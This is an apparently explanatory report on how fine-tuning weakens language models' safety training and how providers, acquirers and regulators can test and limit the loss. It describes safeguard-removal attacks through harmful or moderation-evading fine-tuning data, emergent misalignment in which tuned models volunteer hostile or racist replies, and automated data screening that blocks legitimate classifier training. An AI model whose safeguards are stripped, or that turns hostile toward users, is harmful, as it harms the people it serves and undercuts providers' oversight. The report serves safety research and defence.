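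Text-only tests can miss weakened safety training in models that handle images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tuned Google's Gemma3-4B on a narrow but openly harmful dataset of faces paired with racist answers. On unrelated questions about ordinary pictures, the model scored 70.7 out of 100 for misalignment, compared with 1.4 before tuning. On text-only questions it scored 41.2. With a much smaller adapter, the text score stayed near zero while the image score was already high. The scores are pessimistic because Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three replies to each question, though they saw the same trends with averages.

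The paper also reports a sharp rise when only a tenth of the training data was harmful. The exact size of the rise is doubtful because it gives the same score, 39.12, for this experiment and for the one with the smallest adapter.

### Deliberately harmful data

The results are much more consistent when someone sets out to remove a model's safeguards. In the experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, all three models scored between 4.59 and 4.74 on the five-point AdvBench scale after training on openly harmful data. Fraser and colleagues describe earlier work on Llama 2-Chat and Mixtral, the family that the Aarau hospital used for its discharge notes. Those models' refusal rate for unsafe instructions fell from 100% to about 1%. Roh and colleagues put the cost of removing Llama 2-Chat's safeguards this way at under $200.

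The data doesn't have to look harmful either. Qi and colleagues built a second set of ten examples that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged, and fine-tuning on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards but left its other abilities intact.

Ordinary safety training, as opposed to training designed to resist tampering, gives almost no protection against someone who controls the fine-tuning. The evidence for this is far less mixed than the evidence on fine-tuning with harmless data, and it covers both hosted and downloadable models. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about the gaps they had found before they published, so the company may since have closed those particular gaps.

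### Why the safeguards give way

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. The simplest is that safety training mostly affects how a reply begins. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a whole reply *y* to a request *x* is

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × p(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

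A model that begins its reply with an apology is likely to refuse, while one that begins with an answer tends to keep answering. If safety training mainly made refusing openings more likely, fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers would only have to make those openings less likely for the rest of the refusal to disappear.

Llama-2's safeguards failed after only five updates to its weights in the 2023 ten-example experiment, which fits this account, and Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes relatively superficial changes. But such a quick failure would also fit most of the other explanations. Wang, Hu and colleagues also mention a newer attack that gets past defences protecting only the first words of a reply.

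A second explanation concerns the weights. It pictures a region around the released model, sometimes called a "safety basin", in which small changes to the weights do little harm. Fine-tuning gradually moves the model towards the edge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tested this by tracking the movement during training. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful data and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a direction V that leads towards unsafe behaviour. If θ₀ is the original set of weights and θₜ the set after *t* steps of harmless fine-tuning, the distance travelled in the unsafe direction is

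d(*t*) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The distance grew steadily, and the model's safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The score dropped only from 5 to 4 while the distance went from 0 to 6. Most of the fall came later, although the weights were by then moving more slowly. One would expect this pattern if the weights can move some distance before they leave a safe region.

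The team also moved the original model's weights along V without fine-tuning, and the further they moved them, the less safe the model became. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction itself affects safety, but it doesn't show that all harmless data pushes a model that way. The same model, Qwen3-8B, stayed about as safe as before when Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned it on maths and science.

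Some harmless examples do more damage than others, possibly because they resemble examples in the safety training but call for a different kind of answer. Fine-tuning on them may then change the same parts of the model and overwrite what it learned from safety training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this idea to a 2025 comparison of safety data and fine-tuning data.

The audio experiments support the related idea that closeness to harmful requests matters, though the effect depends on the model. It was clearest in Kimi-Audio, which reached 87.1% with examples close to harmful requests and 5.4% with random ones. Audio Flamingo 3, the third model in the study, showed almost no difference, reaching 14.8% with the examples its own audio encoder placed closest to harmful requests and 13.9% with random ones.

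The last explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request but no longer refuses it. Roh and colleagues studied this in audio models. Fine-tuning these models usually leaves the *encoder*, the part that turns sound into numbers, unchanged, in which case any loss of safety must come from the language model behind it. They identified a pattern of internal activity that separated refused requests from answered ones, and found that fine-tuning on audio weakened this pattern in the later layers. The models with the weakest pattern complied with harmful requests most often. A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought compliance on AdvBench close to zero, so the models could still refuse.

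This is good evidence that fine-tuning can suppress refusal without erasing it. The evidence that recognition survives is weaker. An unchanged encoder shows that the same information reaches the language model, but not that the model still classes a request as harmful. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the pattern comes from comparing 519 refused requests with just one that the model answered. Roh and colleagues believe that in text models, by contrast, fine-tuning overwrites both recognition and refusal.

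*Safety Offset Learning* offers some support for the idea that fine-tuning suppresses safety training in text models. It proposes that a model can learn to answer harmless questions it used to refuse, and then start answering harmful ones too. That would be a problem for an acquirer who fine-tunes a model to make it refuse fewer legitimate requests.

None of this fully explains emergent misalignment, in which a model volunteers harmful ideas. One theory is that the model learned many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on flawed data strengthens a malicious one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* cites evidence that separately tuned models develop similar internal patterns, and that researchers could use a pattern from one model to reduce misalignment in another. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the rival theories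 rest on experiments with different models, data and training methods.

### What keeps the loss small

Adding examples of refusals to the training data helps, and a company that hosts fine-tuning could do this for every customer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset, the share of its replies rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in 250 safety examples reduced that to 21.8%, and using 1,000 made no further difference. When they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced the share from 91.8% to 23.0%. In both cases, the model remained less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

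Careful training settings can also help preserve safety. Qi and colleagues found that larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety more. Another method, SafeLoRA, compares the model's weights before and after safety training and uses the difference to correct an adapter that deviates too far from it. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, SafeLoRA cut Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies after maths training from 6.9% to 3.2%, while accuracy fell by less than one point. With Qwen3-8B and science questions, it made both safety and accuracy worse.

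Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to limit emergent misalignment. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, that copy had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. They could not get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller adjustments removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

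In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were less successful. They tried different training schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training error. Both results can be true, because a model may learn most of a skill well before its training error stops falling. Acquirers who stop early would then give up some fit to their data in exchange for safety.

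Stopping early may also hide a problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, although DeepSeek-V3.1's early copy resisted them better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a similar result for three other remedies, which reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in response to certain prompts, including harmless ones.

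The advice for flawed data also conflicts with the advice for harmless data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety recover with more training on harmless data, while Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment appear late in training on flawed data. An acquirer who can't be sure its data is free of flaws has no single safe point at which to stop training, and would have to save several versions of the model during training and test each.

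Fine-tuning through a provider's service may be safer than the results for open-weight models suggest. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o-mini on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and it became less likely than the original to comply with unsafe requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, whose log mentioned a safety evaluation. They could not see what the safeguards were, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to training without them. But it does show that tuning on harmless data does not always make the product a customer receives less safe.

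### Are newer models more robust?

The two newest of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were also the least prone to emergent misalignment. That is encouraging, but each model had only one training run per dataset. Although Gemma 4's average was low, its shift in deception was 0.425. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the adapters changed its *attention* weights, which control how a model combines information from different parts of a text, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its near-zero result may mean that this kind of fine-tuning has limited effect on the model.

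Comparing older and newer models is even harder when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Llama-2 lost a good deal of safety when Qi and colleagues tuned it on Alpaca in 2023, while later Llama models lost almost none when Wang, Hu and colleagues tuned them on Alpaca. But the two studies scored harm differently, and Qi and colleagues changed all of Llama-2's weights, while Wang, Hu and colleagues trained small adapters on just 1,000 examples. With larger datasets and a stricter measure, Fraser and colleagues found serious losses in Llama-3.2-1B.

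Better safety training before release may not solve the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, though they warn that this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The closed models in these experiments were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on providers' best models while those stay closed to fine-tuning. Deliberate attacks in 2026 still worked on every open-weight model that Wang, Hu and colleagues tried.

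## Does the provider's safety evaluation still hold after fine-tuning?

A provider's safety evaluation may not hold after fine-tuning, because the provider tested different weights. It also tested them with particular instructions, tools and filters, and at a particular *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. These details can change a score. For example, Meta tested an open-weight coding model on written biology and chemistry questions without a system prompt, because the model appeared to do best that way (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026).

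The provider's safety score applies to the original weights in the setup it tested, but the acquirer needs a score for the fine-tuned weights in its own product. Those weights did not exist when the provider ran its tests, and the provider may never see the product.

A provider that enables fine-tuning therefore has to consider many possible models. Tse and colleagues tell developers of open-weight models to reason about "a distribution of possible downstream model variants". Some variants will be as safe as the original, and others won't refuse any request. Nobody can test them all, but a provider can find out how much ordinary variants differ and how dangerous the worst ones could become.

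### Similar training runs, different scores

Fraser and colleagues showed that safety scores can differ between models whose training varied only in the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case among the 150 versions they saved, Llama models trained on the same data, with the same settings and for the same time, complied with between 73% and 82% of the 440 test requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

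Part of the variation comes from testing rather than training. At a temperature of zero, only the seed can explain a difference between two versions. At the more realistic temperature of 0.7, randomness in the replies also contributes. When the team tested a single version five times at 0.7, its score varied between runs, and it varied more after fine-tuning than before. One tuned Llama model, given the same request for cruel remarks about Asian students twice, rebuked the user the first time and wrote a racist attack the second.

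Every combination of model and dataset lost a good deal of safety, but the size of the loss varied. A single test can therefore detect a large loss, but not a difference of a few points between versions. Both models were small, and it is not yet clear whether larger ones vary as much.

Scores for the tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini also varied widely. These versions refused more often than the original, but some of their replies were nastier. One reply threatened to kill a voter, and the original model had produced nothing like it. An acquirer that counted only refusals would have missed these replies.

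A provider can't certify the next customer's fine-tuned model by testing a sample of others, even if that customer follows the same recipe. The acquirer releases only one version, so it has to test that version but not the ones other random seeds would have produced. It has to test again whenever it repeats the training.

### Looking for the worst variant

A provider can find out how dangerous a model could become by fine-tuning it as an attacker would and measuring what it can do. Checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests is not enough, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards grows with the model's size, which would make refusal tests most misleading for the largest models.

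Let C measure capability in a dangerous field. Call the released weights θ, the version that the provider's own attack produces θ₁, and the most capable version that any attacker with the same budget could make θ₂. If the provider's attack works at all,

C(θ) ≤ C(θ₁) ≤ C(θ₂).

Tse and colleagues say such tests give tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. That holds only if the provider attacks its model about as well as a real attacker could. Otherwise, the test shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the provider found, and how much worse it could be remains unknown.

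### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe trying to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

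The researchers imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few attackers were likely to match at the time. They first trained a version that almost never refused requests and did no worse on general tests. They then trained a biology version that could search the web and a cybersecurity version that could run programs.

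The team used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as a baseline for what attackers could already download. It also used OpenAI's closed o3 model for comparison, because the company had judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its internal safety framework. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. On some tests, the team also compared the results with those of human experts.

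| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
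| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The results on long-answer questions about biological threats show why the team didn't rely on the released model. It scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in lab protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

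Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's results on hacking challenges. The original model had never refused these challenges, so removing refusals added nothing. Web search seldom helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Other ways of improving the model's results added no more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

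OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### How far the study can be trusted

Some weaknesses of the study make its conclusion more likely to be right. The team didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it underestimated their worst-case capabilities and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

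Other weaknesses could make the evaluation understate the danger. The specialised training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried further pretraining on the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of slightly more capable models could become dangerous without any one of them appearing to make much difference.

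OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it ran the final experiments. One reviewer, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. Among other changes, OpenAI added training on faulty lab protocols and reran a test that had overestimated the models' performance.

OpenAI partly addressed METR's recommendation to give clear criteria for High. It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but can't check how close either model came to the High threshold. The comparison is reassuring only if OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 was right.

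OpenAI considered only recommendations from METR that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

A provider's worst-case test does not necessarily cover the most capable acquirers. OpenAI's study did not cover actors with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. Such a company might increase the model's dangerous capabilities without meaning to.

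The finding also covers only the models and methods of mid-2025. The gpt-oss weights have not changed since, but attackers may now get more capability from them with better training methods or training data written by stronger models.

### What later releases have reported

OpenAI's example has had some influence, but not every developer of open-weight models has followed it. Meta left harmful fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it intended to explore testing with harmful fine-tuning in future evaluations.

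That assumption is weak for a model that anyone can download. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who lack the skills to do this themselves. Meta also noticed that some models in its tests, such as gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described how to solve a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, possibly because of safety training. Fine-tuned versions might have scored higher. Meta's conclusion that Code World Model performed no better than existing open-weight models may still be right, but its tests did not establish what a modified version could do.

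*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in 2026, to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on hazardous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company found that the modified models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but it published no scores with that conclusion, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. The description covers removing refusals, which was only the first part of OpenAI's method, and does not mention training the models to become better at dangerous tasks.

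Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. In a framework they later wrote together, Zhipu and Concordia AI call worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework's account of the GLM-5.3 release refers only to "safety evaluations", so it is unclear whether Zhipu did this testing on GLM-5.3.

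Even developers who run these tests have no common standard. Casper and colleagues note that results depend on the training settings, and that researchers measure the effort of an attack in different units, such as training steps, computing power or amount of data. Attackers can also change a model without fine-tuning it, for instance by merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights. Two developers could therefore report that their models passed a worst-case test even though the tests used very different attacks.

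### What the acquirer has to test again

A worst-case test measures how much harm someone could do with a model, but it gives an acquirer little information about how its own fine-tuned version will behave. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge notes is unlikely to make it better at hacking. The hospital needs to know whether the model now invents drug doses, reveals patient details or answers requests it used to refuse. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises downstream developers to evaluate performance, safety and fairness for their own use, language and population before deployment.

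The acquirer should run its own tests on the provider's original model, which is the natural baseline. The provider's published score is not a reliable substitute, because the provider may have used other prompts, a different temperature or a different method of judging replies. If the acquirer tests the original and fine-tuned models in the same set-up, it can attribute a difference in results to the fine-tuning, provided the difference is larger than chance would explain. It can then test the finished product with its filters and instructions in place, since that is what people will use.

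An acquirer that retrains every few months should compare each new version with the original model, not only with the previous version. Suppose the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests rises by one percentage point at each of five retrainings. Each increase may look minor, but the final rate is five points above the original. Setting a fixed maximum rate also guards against this gradual rise.

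The tests should cover more than refusals. Fraser and colleagues recommend scoring how harmful the answers are and repeating tests at every setting users can choose. If users can raise the temperature, a test at temperature zero is weak evidence of what they will see. The acquirer also needs ordinary task tests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score.

Running safety tests on a hosted model can get the tester's account flagged. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning while they were running their safety benchmark, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions asked for political persuasion. They dropped those questions and continued with the remaining 430. An acquirer planning similar tests would do well to agree on them with the provider first.

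Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, training method, architecture, tools or form of release. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, adds changes in filters and human oversight to the list. These changes apply to an acquirer roughly as follows.

| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The acquirer has trained again, even on the same data | All safety and task tests on the new version |
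| The provider has supplied a new base model | All tests, on both the new base model and the tuned version |
| The system prompt or temperature is different | Safety and task tests in the new set-up |
| The model can use new tools | The same tests, plus tests for harmful actions |
| Filters or human review have changed | Tests of the whole product |
| The product has new users, languages or purposes | Tests with prompts typical of the new use |
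| A connected system sends different inputs | Tests of the systems working together |

The last row is easy to overlook. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The supplier of the first system updates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse because the ratings now mean something different, even though nobody has changed the alarm system's weights.

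### How many test prompts are enough?

Suppose that a hospital sends its tuned model 300 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

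The hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. At a rate just under 1%, 10,000 harmful requests would produce almost 100 harmful replies.

It takes more prompts to tell whether fine-tuning has made a model worse. Suppose that the original fails on 1% of prompts and the hospital wants to notice a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the power). For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per model is

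n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.03,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004 ≈ 765,

or about 770 prompts for each model. With only 300 each, the hospital would have roughly a 40% chance of detecting the rise, so it would more often than not miss a tripling of the failure rate. The 440-request benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used is also too small for this comparison, though it is large enough to reveal the much bigger losses they found.

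The formula assumes that each model gets a different set of prompts. Using the same prompts for both can reduce the number needed. About 400 are enough if the tuned model fails on every prompt the original failed on, plus some others. The hospital can't know in advance whether this will happen, so planning for 770 is safer.

Mistakes in judging the replies increase the number of prompts needed. Fraser and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 81%. If a judge caught every harmful reply but also flagged 2% of the safe ones, failure rates of 1% and 3% would look like about 3% and 5%, and the hospital would need around 1,550 prompts per model to tell them apart. Having people check the flagged replies may be cheaper than running more prompts.

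This arithmetic is useful only if the prompts are well chosen. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less information than 300 different questions. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test, and a determined user will look for others. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

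### Can a regulator approve later training in advance?

Full retesting after every change is slow, and a new regulatory review each time would be slower still. Medical device regulators have dealt with this by approving some changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its device. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve such plans.

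The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from additional types of scanner. It then sets out a modification protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against preset pass marks and introducing the update. Finally, in an impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

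Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If an updated model fails its tests, the manufacturer doesn't release it. The plan can allow versions to differ between hospitals, but it doesn't permit a hospital to retrain the device however it likes.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software guides medical staff in moving an ultrasound probe so they can take usable pictures of the heart without specialist training. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The device suits this approach because it does one task, and heart specialists can judge whether a new version's pictures are good enough for diagnosis.

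The EU AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk AI system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

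The exemption for systems that continue to learn does not clearly cover scheduled retraining, because a fine-tuned model does not keep learning by itself. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification may help, since it includes only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. Schnurr describes a recruitment system that a company regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data stays the same, but the system's relative accuracy across demographic groups may shift slightly. Schnurr considers this case ambiguous and calls for clearer guidance, possibly with performance thresholds and lists of examples.

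The provider also has some control over which later changes need a new assessment. Schnurr notes that a broader first assessment leaves fewer of them. Since providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, "approved in advance" may mean that only the provider approved the plan. The rules have not yet been tested in practice, because EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone compliance for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028.

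### Why such plans suit narrow products better

A predetermined plan works when its author can list the important ways an update might fail. With ultrasound-guidance software, the inputs are similar from one patient to the next, and a poor picture is easy to recognise. A general model accepts almost any request, and training it on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. For example, models tuned on insecure code began to give hostile advice, and a protocol that tested only their coding would have passed them.

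General-purpose systems also lack a baseline for the comparison. Schnurr observes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, so nobody has set out which later changes would count as planned. The provider of a general model can't fill the gap by listing permitted changes, because it doesn't know what acquirers will use the model for.

The acquirer is in a better position to write such a plan once it has chosen a purpose. A hospital like Aarau could retrain its model each year on recent notes from the same three kinds of case, always starting from the same version of Mixtral. It could repeat the blind scoring by physicians, run the same harmful prompts through the original and the new version, and keep last year's model if the new one fails. This plan would cover updates that the hospital understands well, but not a switch from Mixtral to a newer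 model, which could behave differently from the start and would need a new baseline.

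## How can a provider that hosts fine-tuning limit what customers change?

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can intervene at every stage, because the data, the training run and the finished model are all on its machines. Suppose a newspaper wants to fine-tune a hosted model to sort readers' comments into acceptable and abusive, using 5,000 comments its moderators have already labelled. The provider can vet the newspaper, screen the comments, restrict the training, test the resulting model and monitor how the newspaper uses it. Some of these controls mainly catch malicious customers, and others mainly protect careless ones.

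### Checking the customer

The newspaper first needs an account that can create training jobs. Microsoft requires approval to train GPT-5, and Thinking Machines opened its Tinker service as a private beta with a waiting list, according to *Tinker Is a Hosted Fine-Tuning Service for Open Source LLMs*. OpenAI now accepts only customers who have used its service before, although it gave commercial reasons for this restriction.

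A waiting list limits how many customers can fine-tune a model, but it doesn't verify who they are. An identity check would let the provider ban a person instead of an account, which would make repeated attempts harder. It would also require time and paperwork from applicants, and it wouldn't stop a well-meaning customer from using data that accidentally makes the model less safe.

### Screening the training data

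The newspaper then uploads its comments. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity, the job fails, the customer learns which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft charges nothing.

This is a problem for the newspaper, because its file is full of the abuse the model has to recognise. Ayala (2025) describes a similar case in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the content filters on its finished models, but Microsoft's service still rejected the training data for a classifier because some of it was violent. The organisation could not remove those examples without defeating the purpose of the classifier.

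OpenAI's customers report the same difficulty. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on the company's forum, an academic who studies political discourse could not train GPT-4o mini on data that the service had accepted for GPT-3.5, or on a public collection of political tweets. Another customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged, but the service still blocked the file without identifying the offending lines. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports a similar mismatch on Microsoft's service. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at once on the same data, changing only the label on the instructions, and the service completed one job but blocked the other.

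Most such posts come from people with a grievance, and outsiders can't inspect most of the files, so the posts don't show how often screening goes wrong. Still, it is hard to blame the customer for what happened with the two simultaneous jobs.

Screening data alone does not stop a determined customer, as Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford University policy brief.

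A host could also look for examples that damage safety training even though their content is harmless. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked how harmless training moves a model's weights in an unsafe direction, and used this to score individual examples. They calculate how far one training step on an example would move the weights in the unsafe direction, then subtract how far it would move them in a safe direction. The host could drop the highest-scoring examples or train on them more cautiously. Scoring takes roughly as much computing as one pass of training, and dropping examples may remove some that the customer needs.

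These measures all require the provider to process the customer's data. Microsoft limits the exposure by running its checks in a private workspace in the customer's chosen region and keeping only the verdict on whether the customer can deploy the model. These protections may be enough for a newspaper.

### Limiting the training settings

OpenAI lets customers choose the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A provider could cap both. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates generally weakened safety more, which gives some support for capping them.

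A cap on the number of training steps is harder to justify, because the safest point to stop depends on the data. Testing several saved versions makes more sense. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says that a version is saved after each pass but only the last three are kept, so a safer version from the second pass of a ten-pass job would be lost. Microsoft's service could support a test partway through, because it already pauses reinforcement fine-tuning when a job's cost reaches $5,000 (Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*). At present the pause limits only spending, and a customer who resumes the job faces no further limit.

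### Mixing in other examples

The provider can also add its own safety examples to the newspaper's training data. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, such examples restored part of the safety that GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost through fine-tuning. However, the customer's data changes the same weights and can offset their effect.

Mixing a provider's examples into a customer's training data can reduce what the customer gains from fine-tuning. Amazon's Nova Forge service lets customers blend their own data with examples Amazon has selected (AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises a test on customer feedback. Training on the customer's data alone raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 17 points, but cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75% to 47%. When Amazon's examples made up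 a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy was 74%, but the F1 gain fell to 12 points. Those examples were meant to protect general ability, and safety examples might reduce the gain by more or less.

Customers could add safety examples themselves, but the initial scan may reject files that pair harmful requests with refusals, according to a participant in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, another thread on OpenAI's forum. The host can avoid this problem by adding the examples after the scan.

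### Two defensive training methods

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests several methods that a host could build into every fine-tuning job. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They also trained models on harmless tasks to see whether the defences interfered with learning them.

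The first method penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy L_CE, which is low when the model gives the customer's answers a high probability. The modified objective is

L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀),

where θ is the set of weights in training and θ₀ the original set. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions diverge. The coefficient λ, which the team set at 0.1, determines how strongly the penalty counts. The team measured the divergence on the customer's own examples, so the method needs no extra data. With an adapter, the host can get the original model's predictions by switching the adapter off.

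The second method, which the team calls Interleaving++, adds ordinary helpful answers chosen for their power to counteract misalignment. The team scored each candidate question and answer *d* by

s(*d*) = [L_mis(*d*) − L_al(*d*)] / [L_al(*d*) + ε].

Here L_al is the aligned model's average loss per token on the answer, and L_mis is the average loss of several models the team had deliberately misaligned. A high score means the aligned model would readily give the answer but the misaligned ones would not. The small constant ε stops answers with an unusually low L_al from dominating the ranking.

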